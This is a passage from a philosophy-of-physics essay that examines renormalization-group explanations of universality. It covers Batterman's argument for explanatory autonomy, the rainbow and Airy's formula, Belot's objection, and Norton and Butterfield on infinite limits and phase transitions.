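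A more basic difficulty with block-spin methods is that a coarse-grained system need not have a well-behaved Hamiltonian, as Aernout van Enter, Roberto Fernández and Alan Sokal proved. In parts of the low-temperature region of the Ising model, this happens after a single round of coarse-graining. The probabilities of the block spins are still well defined, but no reasonable set of couplings produces them. The explanation of universality requires the flow on the space of Hamiltonians to be well defined at the critical point, but nobody knows whether it is.

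Arz avoids the problem by following the probabilities directly on a square lattice divided into blocks of four spins. When all four spins match, the block takes their value, and when they split evenly, its value is chosen by a fair coin toss. When they split three to one, the block takes the minority value with probability $\alpha$. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/4, Arz proves that the flow behaves as textbooks describe at every temperature except the critical one, with hotter systems going to complete disorder and colder ones to complete order. For $\alpha$ between 1/4 and 1/2, every system goes to disorder, even one that starts magnetized.

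A rough calculation explains the threshold. In a nearly ordered magnet with a small fraction $p$ of down spins scattered at random, about $4p$ of the blocks contain one down spin, and a fraction $\alpha$ of those turn down. The new fraction of down spins is $4\alpha p$, which exceeds $p$ if $\alpha$ is greater than 1/4. A poor choice of coarse-graining can therefore destroy the order being studied, so the convergence of the flow depends on the method as well as the magnet. The critical point for $\alpha$ below 1/4 remains unsolved, and Arz calls it the most interesting case. The proof does not quite cover the majority rule with ties decided by a coin, $\alpha=0$.

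In *Tensor Renormalization Group Meets Computer Assistance*, Ebel, Kennedy and Rychkov (2025) represent the lattice as a network of arrays of numbers and use a computer, with strict control of rounding errors, to prove that the flow converges. Their proof covers the two-dimensional Ising model for couplings up to 0.12, well inside the high-temperature phase, which ends at the critical coupling of 0.44. They hope to construct the critical fixed point in the same way and think this is within reach.

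To apply the argument to a real fluid such as water, physicists must also infer that the fluid lies in the basin of attraction of the Ising fixed point. They infer this from its dimension, its one-component order parameter and its short-range forces, and they check the inference against measured exponents. The standard explanation does not derive water's Hamiltonian from the forces between its molecules and then follow it to the fixed point.

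## Batterman's argument from asymptotic explanation to autonomy

Since 1992 Batterman has distinguished two kinds of why-question about patterns in nature. A type (i) question asks why one particular system shows a pattern, for example why the density gap in a sample of carbon dioxide closes with an exponent near 0.326. A type (ii) question asks why one can expect the same pattern in systems that differ from one another. Batterman (2004), in *Response to Belot's “Whose Devil?”*, argues that standard philosophical accounts of explanation suit type (i) questions but cannot obviously answer type (ii) questions. The argument for autonomy depends on how physicists answer type (ii) questions. It has five premises:

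1. Why one system shows a pattern is a different question from why varied systems all show it.
2. To answer the question about varied systems, one must explain the pattern's stability, that is, why it survives changes in the systems' details.
3. Separate derivations of the pattern from each system's details do not explain its stability.
4. The RG explains the stability by showing that the details in which the systems differ are irrelevant to their critical behaviour.
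5. The RG can show this only by taking an infinite limit, which no real system reaches.

The conclusion is that the macro-theory is explanatorily independent of the micro-theory.

That conclusion requires a further assumption, and there are two candidates. The first is that a theory can omit details that make no difference to what it explains. Premises 1 to 4 then support a modest form of autonomy, since physicists can explain critical behaviour without knowing which molecules a fluid contains. The second is that a theory of finitely many particles cannot provide an explanation that depends on an infinite limit. With premise 5, this leads to the stronger claim of explanatory irreducibility, that the lower-level theory cannot explain why the higher-level one works. Batterman has used both arguments at different times.

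### Why separate derivations are not enough

The main rival to Batterman's view of explanation is Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, in which one explains an event by deducing it from laws of nature and the conditions that held at the time. Hempel thought this model also covers general patterns. Once we can explain individual rainbows, he wrote, we can speak "derivatively" of explaining rainbows in general, because the explanation accounts for every instance.

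The philosopher Gordon Belot points out that nobody can work through infinitely many sets of raindrops. He therefore reads Hempel charitably, as asking for some demonstration that rainbows survive realistic changes in the drops. Batterman replies that this gets the order of explanation backwards. Each deduction uses drops of particular shapes and sizes, and doesn't show which of those details could change without losing the rainbow. If we first show that most of the details do not matter, we can explain any single rainbow as an instance of the general pattern.

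Batterman also quotes the physicist Michael Fisher. Even if a large enough computer solved Schrödinger's equation for some material and produced the right critical exponent, Fisher says, "one would still have no understanding of why this was the case", since the theorist's task is to explain why the exponent depends on dimension and symmetry and on little else.

Premise 3 is convincing for a calculation of this kind, but it does not apply to every derivation about a single system. If a physicist derives water's exponent by following the RG flow to a fixed point, the derivation also shows which features of water could have been different, and so answers both why-questions. The difference between the questions therefore does not by itself imply that they need answers from different theories.

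### Taking a limit to discard details

Asymptotic explanation is Batterman's name for explaining a pattern by taking a limit that shows which details do not matter to it. Hooker, reviewing *The Devil in the Details*, the book in which Batterman developed the idea, illustrates it with a pendulum. The period of a pendulum of length $L$ that swings out to a maximum angle $\theta$, in radians, is

$$P=2\pi\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}}\left(1+\frac{\theta^2}{16}+\dots\right)$$

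As the swing gets smaller, the terms in $\theta$ vanish and the period comes to depend only on the length and on gravity. At 20 degrees the correction is 0.8 per cent, and at 5 degrees it is 0.05 per cent. The formula therefore explains why pendulums of the same length keep almost the same time when their swings are small, even if the swings differ in size.

The period is also independent of the bob's mass, but for a different reason. Gravity pulls on the bob in proportion to its mass, and the bob resists acceleration in the same proportion, so the mass cancels exactly at every angle. Hooker similarly notes that conservation of energy makes many details of a system's motion irrelevant, with no need to take a limit. These cases matter for premise 5 because they show that physicists can sometimes establish irrelevance without taking a limit. Batterman must therefore show that critical phenomena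 are different in this respect.

The pendulum's limit is also regular, meaning that the behaviour at small angles smoothly approaches the behaviour at zero. In a singular limit, the behaviour at the limit differs in kind from the behaviour approaching it. Batterman (1995), in *Theories between theories*, applied this distinction to whole theories. Special relativity reduces to Newtonian mechanics through a regular limit as speeds become small compared with the speed of light. The limits that connect wave optics to ray optics and quantum mechanics to classical mechanics are singular, and Batterman denies that these are genuine reductions.

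### Kadanoff's parameter

Batterman takes the definition of stability in premise 2 from a lecture that Kadanoff published in 1971. Kadanoff imagined adding a parameter $\lambda$ to the Hamiltonian, so that changing $\lambda$ gradually from 0 to 1 turns one system into another. The change might turn nickel into iron, or add next-nearest-neighbour interactions to a magnet in which only nearest neighbours interact. Questions about how different phase transitions are related then become questions about how the magnetization depends on $\lambda$.

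Let $m_0(h,t)$ be the magnetization as a function of field and reduced temperature when $\lambda=0$. Universality implies that for other values of $\lambda$

$$M(h,t,\lambda)=a\,m_0(bh,\,ct)$$

where the numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ depend on $\lambda$. These are the substance-specific factors in Kadanoff's version of universality. If $m_0=Bt^{\beta}$ in zero field, for some constant $B$, then

$$M=aB(ct)^{\beta}=\left(aBc^{\beta}\right)t^{\beta}$$

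Changing $\lambda$ alters the factor in front but not the power, provided one measures $t$ from the new critical temperature, which also depends on $\lambda$.

Batterman's example is a magnet in which $\lambda$ is the ratio of the next-nearest-neighbour interaction strength to the nearest-neighbour interaction strength. On a square lattice, a spin's next-nearest neighbours are the four spins diagonal to it. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the critical temperature rises from about $2.27J/k$ to $5.26J/k$, but the critical exponent $\beta$ remains 1/8.

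The stability has limits. When $\lambda$ is negative, the diagonal interaction favours opposite spins. Aligning all the spins then satisfies every nearest-neighbour bond but none of the diagonal ones. Rows that alternate between up and down satisfy all the diagonal bonds but only half of the nearest-neighbour ones, and they have the lower energy once $\lambda$ falls below $-1/2$. The magnet then orders in stripes, and its net magnetization is no longer the order parameter.

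Kadanoff's list of possible changes includes a change from the Ising model to the Heisenberg model, which has $n=3$. Batterman notes that this change leads to a different phase transition problem.

Batterman defines a universality class as a set of systems that such changes connect without altering the critical behaviour. By that definition, the behaviour of a class is trivially stable under the changes, so citing the stability cannot explain it. The RG explains why some Hamiltonians are connected in this way and others are not. A change in $\lambda$ preserves the exponents if it keeps the critical Hamiltonian within the same basin of attraction.

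Kadanoff's parameter also gives Batterman a better argument for premise 3 than the impracticality of working through every case. Most of the Hamiltonians between nickel and iron do not describe any real metal. Derivations for all the real metals would therefore leave out most of the path, and we could not learn from them whether small changes along it make a difference. The RG covers possible systems as well as actual ones.

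Batterman bases premise 5 on the fact that only a system with an infinite correlation length stays critical through infinitely many rounds of the RG, and no finite sample has one. He still takes the RG to describe real systems, because the flow around the fixed point also accounts for large ones near their critical points.

### The rainbow

Batterman's most detailed example outside critical phenomena is the rainbow. Descartes and Newton explained it with ray optics. A ray of sunlight enters a raindrop, reflects once off the back and leaves again. Let $x$ be the distance between the incoming ray and the line through the drop's centre, as a fraction of the drop's radius. The ray turns through an angle

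$$D=180^\circ+2i-4r,\qquad \sin i=x,\quad \sin r=\frac{x}{n}$$

where $n$, about 1.33 for water, measures how strongly the drop bends light. This angle is 180 degrees for a ray through the centre, falls to a minimum of 138 degrees at $x\approx0.86$ and then rises again. Near the minimum, $D$ hardly changes with $x$, so light that enters across a broad band leaves in almost the same direction. Rays that enter between $x=0.81$ and $x=0.91$, which cover about a sixth of the drop's face, all leave within one degree of the minimum. An observer sees a bright arc 42 degrees from the point opposite the sun.

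If $\delta$ is the angle beyond the minimum, in radians, then $\delta\approx4.9\,(x-0.86)^2$. The brightness depends on how much of the drop's face sends light into each small range of angles, so it is proportional to

$$\frac{dx}{d\delta}\propto\frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta}}$$

Ray optics thus predicts infinite brightness at the edge of the bow and darkness just outside it. The edge is a caustic, the envelope of a family of rays. *Common principles behind rainbows and boat wakes* (2025) gives a familiar example, the bright curves that sunlight makes on the bottom of a swimming pool.

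Caustics are stable in the sense Batterman needs. Slightly flattening a drop changes the curve of $D$ against $x$ a little and moves its minimum. But a small smooth change cannot remove a rounded minimum, and near any such minimum the brightness still varies as $1/\sqrt\delta$. One can therefore explain, without tracing rays through each drop, why drops of many shapes produce a bow.

Real rainbows are not infinitely bright. Some also have faint extra arcs just inside the main one, called supernumerary bows, which observers recorded as early as the 13th century. *From Alexander of Aphrodisias to Young and Airy* recounts how Thomas Young explained these arcs by the interference of light waves at the beginning of the 19th century. Two rays that enter on opposite sides of $x=0.86$ can leave in the same direction after travelling slightly different distances, and their waves then reinforce or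 cancel each other. In 1836 George Airy turned this idea into a formula. For light of wavelength $\ell$ and a drop of radius $R$, the brightness near the bow is

$$I(\delta)\propto\left(\frac{R}{\ell}\right)^{1/3}\mathrm{Ai}^2\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{w}\right),\qquad w\approx1.70\left(\frac{\ell}{2\pi R}\right)^{2/3}$$

where the Airy function is

$$\mathrm{Ai}(z)=\frac1\pi\int_0^\infty\cos\!\left(\frac{s^3}{3}+zs\right)ds$$

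Lecture notes from the University of Rochester (2004) derive the brightness as the square of an integral of this kind. The cubic term comes from the shape of the wavefront as it leaves the drop.

For a drop one millimetre across and green light, $w$ is about 0.30 degrees. The brightest point lies 0.31 degrees inside the angle that ray optics predicts. At the predicted angle, where ray optics gives infinite brightness, the brightness is 44 per cent of the maximum. The first supernumerary arc lies about one degree inside and is 61 per cent as bright as the main bow. The sun is half a degree wide, so these features partly blur together in a real sky.

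Batterman writes that rainbows always have the same spacings and intensities even though rain showers differ. Taken literally, this is wrong, because $w$ depends on the size of the drops. Drops a tenth as wide produce fringes 4.6 times as far apart. The function $\mathrm{Ai}^2$ and the ratios between the spacings are the same for all drops, but the scale varies with drop size. This is the same kind of universality as in Kadanoff's formula for magnets, where the function stays fixed and its variables are rescaled. This universality also extends beyond rainbows, since *Common principles behind rainbows and boat wakes* applies Airy's treatment to boat wakes and quantum wave packets.

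Airy's formula also shows why the limit of zero wavelength is singular. As $\ell/R$ shrinks, the main peak becomes narrower and taller without bound. At any fixed angle inside the bow, the brightness oscillates faster and faster between zero and twice the ray-optics value as the wavelength shrinks. It therefore has no limit, although its average over a small range of angles approaches the ray-optics value. The physicist Michael Berry, whom Hooker quotes from Batterman's book, describes the pattern as "wave fringes decorating ray singularities". Batterman concludes that a third theory, catastrophe optics, describes the region between waves and rays.

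Physicists have a more exact wave theory of the drop. In 1908 Gustav Mie calculated how a sphere scatters light according to Maxwell's equations, and in the 1960s Moyses Nussenzveig found Airy's integral within Mie's mathematics. According to Physics World's *Deconstructing rainbows*, the deeper theories do not necessarily explain natural rainbows better, because the fine details that only they predict are obscured. This supports Batterman's view that more detail need not mean a better explanation. But Nussenzveig's work also shows that one can derive the simpler theory from the fundamental one.

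### Belot's objection

Batterman argues that wave optics is explanatorily inadequate, because an explanation of the universal features of rainbows must refer to rays and caustics, which belong to ray optics, the older theory it replaced. Belot (2003), in *Whose Devil?*, objects that one can define the mathematics of ray optics within the mathematics of wave optics. Only the wave mathematics then needs a physical interpretation, and the explanation uses nothing from outside the fundamental theory.

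Belot imagines a mathematician who knows nothing about light. We give her the wave equation as a mathematical problem, and she works out its approximate solutions for small wavelengths. She also proves that their structure survives certain changes in the boundary conditions. To turn her results into an explanation of the rainbow, we need to tell her what the intensity of light is, that the boundary conditions represent water drops in white light, and that the changes she studied represent changes in the drops' shape. Belot sees no need to mention rays in any of this.

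Batterman's answer focuses on the shape of the drops. When the wavelength is small, the light concentrates near certain lines that leave the drop. To explain how the rainbow persists when the drops change shape, we have to describe how these lines and their envelope respond. The lines are rays and their envelope is the caustic, so the explanation still uses the language of ray optics.

This reply does not answer the objection, because we can derive the lines from wave theory itself. The wave at any point is a sum of many contributions with different phases. At short wavelengths nearly all of them cancel, except where the phase is stationary, meaning that it hardly changes from one contribution to the next. Each stationary point corresponds to one of the lines, and a caustic occurs where two such points merge. We can prove, without assuming that light consists of rays, that the merging survives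 small changes in the drop. Hooker makes the related point that we may have to explain a report of a flying saucer by saying that a cloud looked like one, but that this does not commit us to the existence of flying saucers.

Michael Redhead similarly accused Batterman of treating auxiliary mathematics as part of the physical world. Batterman denies believing that rays exist. He holds that an idealization can be essential to an explanation without representing anything real, and he compares the rainbow with the Aharonov–Bohm effect, in which an electron travelling around a magnetized coil picks up a phase even though there is no magnetic field along its path. If physicists treat the coil as infinitely long and thin, they can count the electron's loops around a line removed from space, and so explain why going around twice gives twice the phase. On this view, a theory without the idealization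 explains less, even though the line is not real.

Batterman also argues that the wave equation breaks down at zero wavelength and that this boundary dominates the behaviour of the rainbow. He compares the boundary with a shock wave in a gas. If we treat the gas as a continuous fluid, the shock shrinks to a surface on which the equations of fluid mechanics fail, but the surface still constrains how the flows on its two sides fit together. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because no raindrop is at the zero-wavelength boundary. For the one-millimetre drop, $\ell/R$ is about 0.001, and at that value the wave equation holds and Airy's formula gives finite answers.

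Belot's objection is compatible with premises 1 to 4. Belot's mathematician still takes a limit and proves a result about stability, so her work is an asymptotic explanation, as Batterman points out. The objection instead blocks the further inference that the fundamental theory is inadequate because a limit is needed. Saatsi, in *Realism and Explanatory Perspectives*, also uses the different explanations of the rainbow as a test case, but judges explanations by what they reveal about how the bow depends on other things. By that standard, ray optics can explain something about the bow even if wave optics is not deficient.

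### How the argument changed

In "Multiple Realizability and Universality" (2000), Batterman proposed that multiple realizability is a form of universality and that the RG is a model for explaining it. This version of the argument needs only premises 1 to 4, since its main claim is that one explains a shared pattern by showing that the differences are irrelevant. Applying it to psychology or economics would require a further premise, that something like the RG exists for those sciences. *The Devil in the Details* (2002) added the claim that fundamental theories are inadequate, and with it the premise that explanations must refer to structures from the limiting theory. Belot objects to this addition.

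Batterman (2004), in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, makes the bolder claim that phase transitions such as boiling and magnetization involve real physical discontinuities, which mathematical singularities represent correctly. He is replying to Callender, who had argued that physicists take thermodynamics too seriously if they insist that a phase transition must be a singularity, because real systems are finite. Batterman thinks a smooth curve cannot represent a discontinuity, however closely it approximates one.

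The crude model of a cold magnet shows why the limit is singular. Its average magnetization per spin is $m\tanh(Nmh/kT)$. This tends to $m$ if we let $N$ go to infinity before reducing a positive field $h$ to zero, but if we reduce the field first, it is 0 however large $N$ becomes. Batterman makes the same point about $N$ and temperature, since a finite system has no phase transition however close it gets to the critical temperature.

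Batterman also takes mean-field theory's wrong exponent as a sign that the infinite limit is singular at the critical point. This inference is doubtful because exact treatments of the two-dimensional Ising model use the same limit and give the right exponent. The mean-field error therefore comes from neglecting fluctuations.

Batterman's other example of a real discontinuity is a drop of water that breaks away from a tap. The neck of water above the drop thins until, just before it breaks, its thickness is smaller than any other large-scale length in the problem, such as the width of the tap. The neck therefore keeps the same shape as it shrinks. Jens Eggers showed that one can continue the equations of fluid mechanics from before the break to after it without including any molecular length. The final shape does not depend on how the drop formed, so a drop from a tap breaks in the same way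 as one from a wave on a lake.

The same research includes a case of discontinuity without universal behaviour. When the fluid inside the drop is much less viscous than the fluid around it, the drop still breaks in two, but its shape at the break depends on how it started. The 2005 argument therefore does not need premises 1 to 4. If real discontinuities exist and only infinite systems can represent them, a single substance that boils would be enough to make the case against reduction.

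Batterman's next papers put more weight on the claim that idealizations are indispensable. In *Idealization and modeling* (2008), Batterman compares the fluid theory of breaking drops with simulations of individual molecules and argues that the continuum is "explanatorily ineliminable". In *Emergence, Singularities, and Symmetry Breaking* (2009, published in a journal in 2011), he argues that singularities are crucial to understanding some emergent features of the world. Juha Saatsi and Alexander Reutlinger summarize this line of thought as the claim that the need for infinite limits reveals a limitation in any theory that describes matter as a finite collection of atoms.

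This version depends on a strong form of premise 5, according to which no adequate explanation can do without infinite limits. Physicists' use of these limits does not establish that, since they might use them only for convenience. However, the argument no longer requires discontinuities in matter itself, and it can treat the infinite system as an idealization. Norton and Butterfield contest what such limits imply about real systems.

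From 2017 the emphasis moved back to stability. Batterman's *Autonomy of Theories* (2017) starts from the success of fluid mechanics, which predicts and explains how liquids flow even though it treats them as continuous and ignores their molecules. He asks how this is possible when the molecules of different liquids have so little in common, and argues that a standard reduction to molecular theory does not answer the question. *A Middle Way* (2021) centers on the same question and also emphasizes scales between the atomic and the everyday. *Robert W Batterman, A Middle Way*, in the BJPS Review of Books, praises the question but regards Batterman's answer as a return to his earlier position that the lower-level details can be ignored.

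In this later work autonomy is the fact to be explained, whereas in the original argument it was the conclusion. The change makes premises 1 to 4 central again, but it also makes the argument easier for a reductionist to accept. Batterman insists that the block-spin method starts from microscopic Hamiltonians and can therefore explain universality without assuming it. A reductionist can reply that the method then explains, from the lower level, why the higher-level theory works.

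Batterman still needs premise 5 to resist this reply. In *Philosophical Implications of Kadanoff's Work on the Renormalization Group* (2017), he defends it by arguing that anyone who considers infinite limits a mere convenience should be able to say how to find a fixed point without infinitely many iterations, even if the method is very inconvenient. He writes that he has not seen even a sketch of how to do so.

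## Norton and Butterfield on what the infinite limit describes

Premise 5 of Batterman's argument is that the RG can show which details are irrelevant only by taking an infinite limit, which no real system reaches. Physicists do take such limits, but "letting $N$ go to infinity" can mean either finding the value that a property approaches in larger and larger finite systems, or finding the properties of a system with infinitely many parts. Norton argues that the explanation of universality needs only the first kind of limit. Butterfield thinks that physicists can deduce strikingly new behaviour by taking an infinite limit, but that only a weaker form of this behaviour, which finite systems already show, is physically real.

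### Approximations, idealizations and three growing solids

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, uses "approximation" for an inexact description of a system. An idealization, in his usage, is a second system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties describe the first system inexactly. One of his examples is a body of unit mass that falls through a thin medium. If $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $k$ measures the friction, its speed after a time $t$ is

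$$v=\frac{g}{k}\left(1-e^{-kt}\right)=gt-\frac{gkt^2}{2}+\dots$$

When $k$ is 0.01 per second, the simpler formula $v=gt$ is about 1 per cent too high after two seconds. For this body, $v=gt$ is an approximation. It is also exactly true of another body that falls through a vacuum, and that body is an idealization.

We can always turn an idealization into an approximation by dropping the second system and keeping the description, but we cannot always do the reverse. A colony of bacteria that keeps doubling follows an exponential law more and more closely as it grows, because it matters less and less that bacteria come in whole numbers. But an infinite colony would not follow the law perfectly, since the law would then reduce to "infinity equals infinity."

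Norton illustrates the possibilities with three sequences of growing solids and the ratio of their surface area to their volume.

| Solid | Area divided by volume | Limit of the ratio | Infinite solid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule: a cylinder of radius 1 and length $a$ with rounded ends | $(2\pi a+4\pi)/(\pi a+4\pi/3)$ | 2 | cylinder, ratio 2 |
| Sphere of radius $r$ | $3/r$ | 0 | none |
| Ellipsoid of half-length $a$, with radius 1 at its middle | close to $\pi^2a/(4\pi a/3)$ for large $a$ | $3\pi/4\approx2.36$ | cylinder, ratio 2 |

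A capsule with $a=100$ has a ratio of 2.013, so the infinite cylinder is a good idealization of long capsules. The spheres have no such idealization. All points on a sphere are the same finite distance from its centre, so an infinitely large sphere is impossible. Zero is still a good approximation to the ratio for a very large sphere.

The ellipsoid is the most instructive case because an infinite solid exists but has the wrong ratio. As the ellipsoid gets longer, any fixed stretch around its middle looks more like a cylinder. But the ellipsoid tapers along its whole length, and stretching it only spreads the same taper over a longer distance. At $a=10$ the ratio is already 2.37. Using the infinite cylinder to estimate the ratio of a long ellipsoid would give an answer 15 per cent too low.

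Infinite physical systems can differ from finite ones more drastically. Norton describes a row of masses connected by springs, a simple model of a crystal. A finite row at rest stays at rest. If the row is infinite, Newton's laws also allow it to start moving spontaneously, which violates both determinism and the conservation of energy. Norton constructs such a motion by making two neighbouring masses move as $e^{-1/t}/t$, a function whose derivatives are all zero at $t=0$. The equations then determine how the next mass must move to drive them, then the mass beyond it, and so on without end. In a finite row the last mass has nothing to drive it, so the construction fails. Mathematicians who study infinite systems rule out such motions with extra conditions, for example by limiting how far the masses can move. Norton concludes that when finite and infinite systems disagree, theorists adjust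 the infinite ones.

This example is a good reason to check infinite systems before relying on them, but it does not apply directly to critical exponents. The Ising model assigns probabilities to arrangements of spins and has no equations of motion, so it cannot fail in this way.

### Does a round of the RG need a finite system?

Norton also argues from the mathematics of the RG itself. A round replaces a system of $N$ components and Hamiltonian $H$ with one of $N'=N/b^d$ components and Hamiltonian $H'$, where $d$ is the dimension. Both describe the same piece of matter, so their partition functions must be equal:

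$$Z(H)=Z'(H')$$

The rules for transforming other quantities follow from this equation. For example, the free energy per component grows by a factor of $b^d$, because the same total is divided among fewer components. But the partition function of an infinite system is zero or infinite, which makes the equation uninformative. Norton infers that the RG flow runs through finite systems, and that physicists add the critical fixed point to the diagram only as a limit.

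He compares the flow with a map that doubles the curvature of every sphere. If we arrange spheres along a line by curvature, the map moves each one further from zero. We can add a point at zero, which the map leaves unchanged, but no sphere has zero curvature. He calls critical points "mathematical pegs on which to hang limit properties".

The argument about partition functions is too strong, because one can write the same calculation in terms of the free energy per site. The one-dimensional Ising chain makes this easy to check. Summing over every second spin gives the new coupling $K'=\tfrac12\ln\cosh2K$ and also a constant factor of $2\sqrt{\cosh2K}$ for each spin removed. For a closed ring of $N$ spins,

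$$Z_N(K)=\left(2\sqrt{\cosh2K}\right)^{N/2}Z_{N/2}(K')$$

Let $g(K)$ be the limit of $(\ln Z_N)/N$, which is the free energy per site divided by $-kT$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $N$ gives

$$g(K)=\tfrac12\ln\left(2\sqrt{\cosh2K}\right)+\tfrac12\,g(K')$$

Every term is now finite. At $K=1$ the two terms on the right are 0.678 and 0.449, and their sum, 1.127, equals the exact value of $g(1)=\ln(2\cosh1)$. The rule for the coupling involves only one spin and its two neighbours, so it does not depend on the length of the chain. We can therefore carry out a round of the RG without assuming that the chain is finite.

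But the calculation does not require an infinite chain either. The function $g$ is the limit of a property of finite rings, and at $K=1$ a ring of 100 spins already has a value of $(\ln Z_N)/N$ within about $10^{-14}$ of it. In Norton's terms, $g$ gives an approximation. Of the textbooks he cites, David Ruelle's treats the systems it studies as actually infinite, whereas the one by Le Bellac, Mortessagne and Batrouni requires only that each quantity per unit volume approach a finite value. Norton (2012), in *Infinite Idealizations*, calls these the strong and weak forms of the thermodynamic limit. The weak form is enough to write down the RG equations for the chain, which is all Norton needs to resist premise 5.

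### Infinite systems whose Hamiltonian disappears

Van Enter, Fernández and Sokal (1992), in *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations*, also start from the fact that the usual formula for the new Hamiltonian is valid only in a finite volume. The energy of an infinite lattice is almost always infinite, so they define a round of the RG by its effect on the probabilities of spin arrangements. If $\mu(\omega)$ is the probability of an arrangement $\omega$ and $T(\omega\to\omega')$ is the chance that it produces the block spins $\omega'$, then formally

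$$\mu'(\omega')=\sum_\omega\mu(\omega)\,T(\omega\to\omega')$$

On an infinite lattice, a suitable integral replaces the sum. One must then find a Hamiltonian that would produce the new probabilities. Van Enter and colleagues prove that at most one such Hamiltonian exists (apart from trivial rewritings), and that when it does exist, it varies continuously with the original Hamiltonian. In many cases, however, no such Hamiltonian exists.

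They develop an example from Robert Israel's work that shows how this can happen. On a square lattice, they keep the spins whose coordinates are both even and sum over the rest, the internal spins. Suppose the kept spins alternate between up and down in a chessboard pattern. Each internal spin with kept neighbors then has one that points up and one that points down, so their effects on it cancel. The internal spins whose coordinates are both odd form a square lattice, with another internal spin in the middle of each bond.

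Summing over these middle spins works as it does in a chain and leaves an effective coupling of $\tfrac12\ln\cosh2K$. A square lattice becomes ordered when its coupling exceeds 0.441, which here requires $K$ above 0.764. Below about 58 per cent of the critical temperature, the internal spins can therefore be in either of two phases, mostly up or mostly down.

Kept spins very far away can determine which phase the internal spins are in, and the internal spins then affect a kept spin at the centre, even if all the kept spins in between stay in the chessboard pattern. No Hamiltonian can produce this effect if the total strength of the interactions at each site is finite. The proof works because patterns that match the chessboard over a large region have positive probability, even though the perfect chessboard has zero probability.

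Finite lattices always have a new Hamiltonian, because a finite set of internal spins has no phase transition. This supports Norton's warning that an infinite system can lack a property that every finite system in the sequence has. But van Enter and colleagues apply the RG rigorously to infinite systems, so the method is not restricted to finite ones. Considering only finite lattices would not help much either. As a lattice grows, the kept spin at its centre remains sensitive to the spins near the edge, so the new Hamiltonians cannot converge to one with interactions of finite total strength.

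The chessboard example is well below the critical temperature, but universality concerns what happens near it. Van Enter reviews the later results in *The Renormalization-Group peculiarities of Griffiths and Pearce*. Haller and Kennedy proved that, for two particular coarse-graining rules, one round is well defined in a region that includes a critical point. Other rules turn a critical system into one without a Hamiltonian, and similar failures occur with momentum-space methods. Even the favourable results cover only one round, while the explanation of universality needs many successive rounds.

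Van Enter and colleagues argue that trying to avoid the problem by following the probabilities alone, without Hamiltonians, would lose some of the exponents. In principle one can obtain $\eta$ from the probabilities, because it concerns only the critical point. But $\nu$ depends on changes in temperature, which enters the theory through the Hamiltonian.

### Universality as a deduction from statistical mechanics

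Norton concludes that the RG provides an ordinary covering-law explanation of the kind Hempel described. The general theory is statistical mechanics, the particular conditions are a broad class of Hamiltonians, and the shared critical exponents follow deductively from these. He agrees that many scientific explanations do not fit Hempel's model, but he thinks this one does. Because the deduction leads from a theory of molecules to thermodynamic behaviour, he also regards it as a reduction in Nagel's sense, or something close to it.

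Norton's version starts from a whole class of Hamiltonians, so Batterman's complaint about separate deductions does not apply to it. A single argument covers every member of the class, including possible materials that nobody has made. It therefore explains why the pattern persists when the details change, as premise 2 requires.

A stronger reservation is that the deduction is incomplete, because the flow is still only assumed to converge for three-dimensional fluids and magnets. This gap does not support Batterman's position, since his own account of universality relies on the same assumption.

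### Steep curves and sudden jumps

Whereas Norton wants to do without infinite systems, Butterfield is happy to use them in deductions. Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that is novel and robust compared with some other class of systems, such as a system's own parts or its smaller relatives. He understands reduction much as Nagel did. He defends two theses:

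1. By letting a parameter $N$ go to infinity, one can deduce behaviour that is novel and robust in a strong sense. Emergence is therefore compatible with reduction.
2. A weaker but still vivid form of the behaviour appears before the limit, at finite $N$, and only this form is physically real.

According to Butterfield, some of the dispute about reduction arises because "statistical mechanics" is a vague label. One can deduce a true singularity from the theory if it includes infinite limits, but not if it covers only finite systems, in which case the singularity looks irreducible.

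He illustrates both theses with a sequence of functions:

$$g_N(x)=\begin{cases}-1 & x\le-1/N\\ Nx & -1/N\le x\le1/N\\ +1 & x\ge1/N\end{cases}$$

Each function $g_N$ is flat, then rises in a straight line through zero, and then is flat again. As $N$ increases, the rise gets steeper, and in the limit the function jumps from $-1$ to $+1$ at $x=0$. Let $f_N$ be 1 if $g_N$ is discontinuous and 0 if it is continuous. Then $f_N=0$ for every finite $N$, but $f_\infty=1$. If we looked only at $f$, the infinite case would seem completely different from all the finite ones, and how it could describe a finite system well would be mysterious.

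The mystery disappears when we look at $g$. For $N$ equal to a million, $g_N$ and its limit differ only where $x$ is within a millionth of zero. However large $N$ is, $g_N$ is still near 0 at nonzero points close enough to zero, while the limit there is $\pm1$. But the area between the two graphs is only $1/N$.

Butterfield compares $x$ with the magnetic field on a cold magnet and $g_N$ with its average magnetization, which also changes more steeply as the magnet gets larger. This answers Batterman's objection that a smooth curve cannot represent a jump. The magnetization of a real magnet need not jump, as long as it changes too steeply for an instrument to distinguish the change from a jump. Norton adds that a true jump in a real substance would refute the atomic theory of matter, and he quotes Michael Fisher's observation that experiments on small samples find rounded transitions.

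A magnet in zero field is a harder test. In the crude model with only two states, all up and all down, the two directions cancel, so the average magnetization is exactly zero for every finite $N$, and so is its limit. An infinite Ising magnet at low temperature has one state magnetized upwards and another magnetized downwards, so it looks more like a real magnet than the limit of the finite averages does. But we can follow Butterfield's advice and choose a different quantity. The average size of the magnetization per spin, ignoring its direction, is $m$ for every $N$ in the crude model.

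Butterfield also adopts Paul Mainwood's proposal about what it means for a finite system to have a phase transition. On this proposal, a kettle of water boils if the limit of its free energy has a singularity and the kettle contains enough molecules. "Enough" is vague, but the ordinary concept of boiling is vague too. A greater difficulty is that one finite object can belong to several sequences. We can imagine extending a thin film in two directions or in all three, and the two limits have different critical exponents. Something about the film itself, such as the ratio of its thickness to its correlation length, must determine which limit describes it better.

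Butterfield and Bouatta (2011) admit in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* that most systems do not have a well-defined thermodynamic limit. In *Less is Different*, Butterfield points out that a model magnet becomes unrealistic long before it is infinite, because gravity and the curvature of spacetime matter at cosmic sizes. Increasing $N$ therefore improves the description only up to a point.

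### Universality with a known error

The step function is relevant to singularities, but a single magnet is enough to produce a singularity. Universality also requires that different systems resemble one another, and an answer to premise 5 should show that finite systems can resemble one another too. Butterfield discusses one such case, a roulette wheel that Henri Poincaré analysed.

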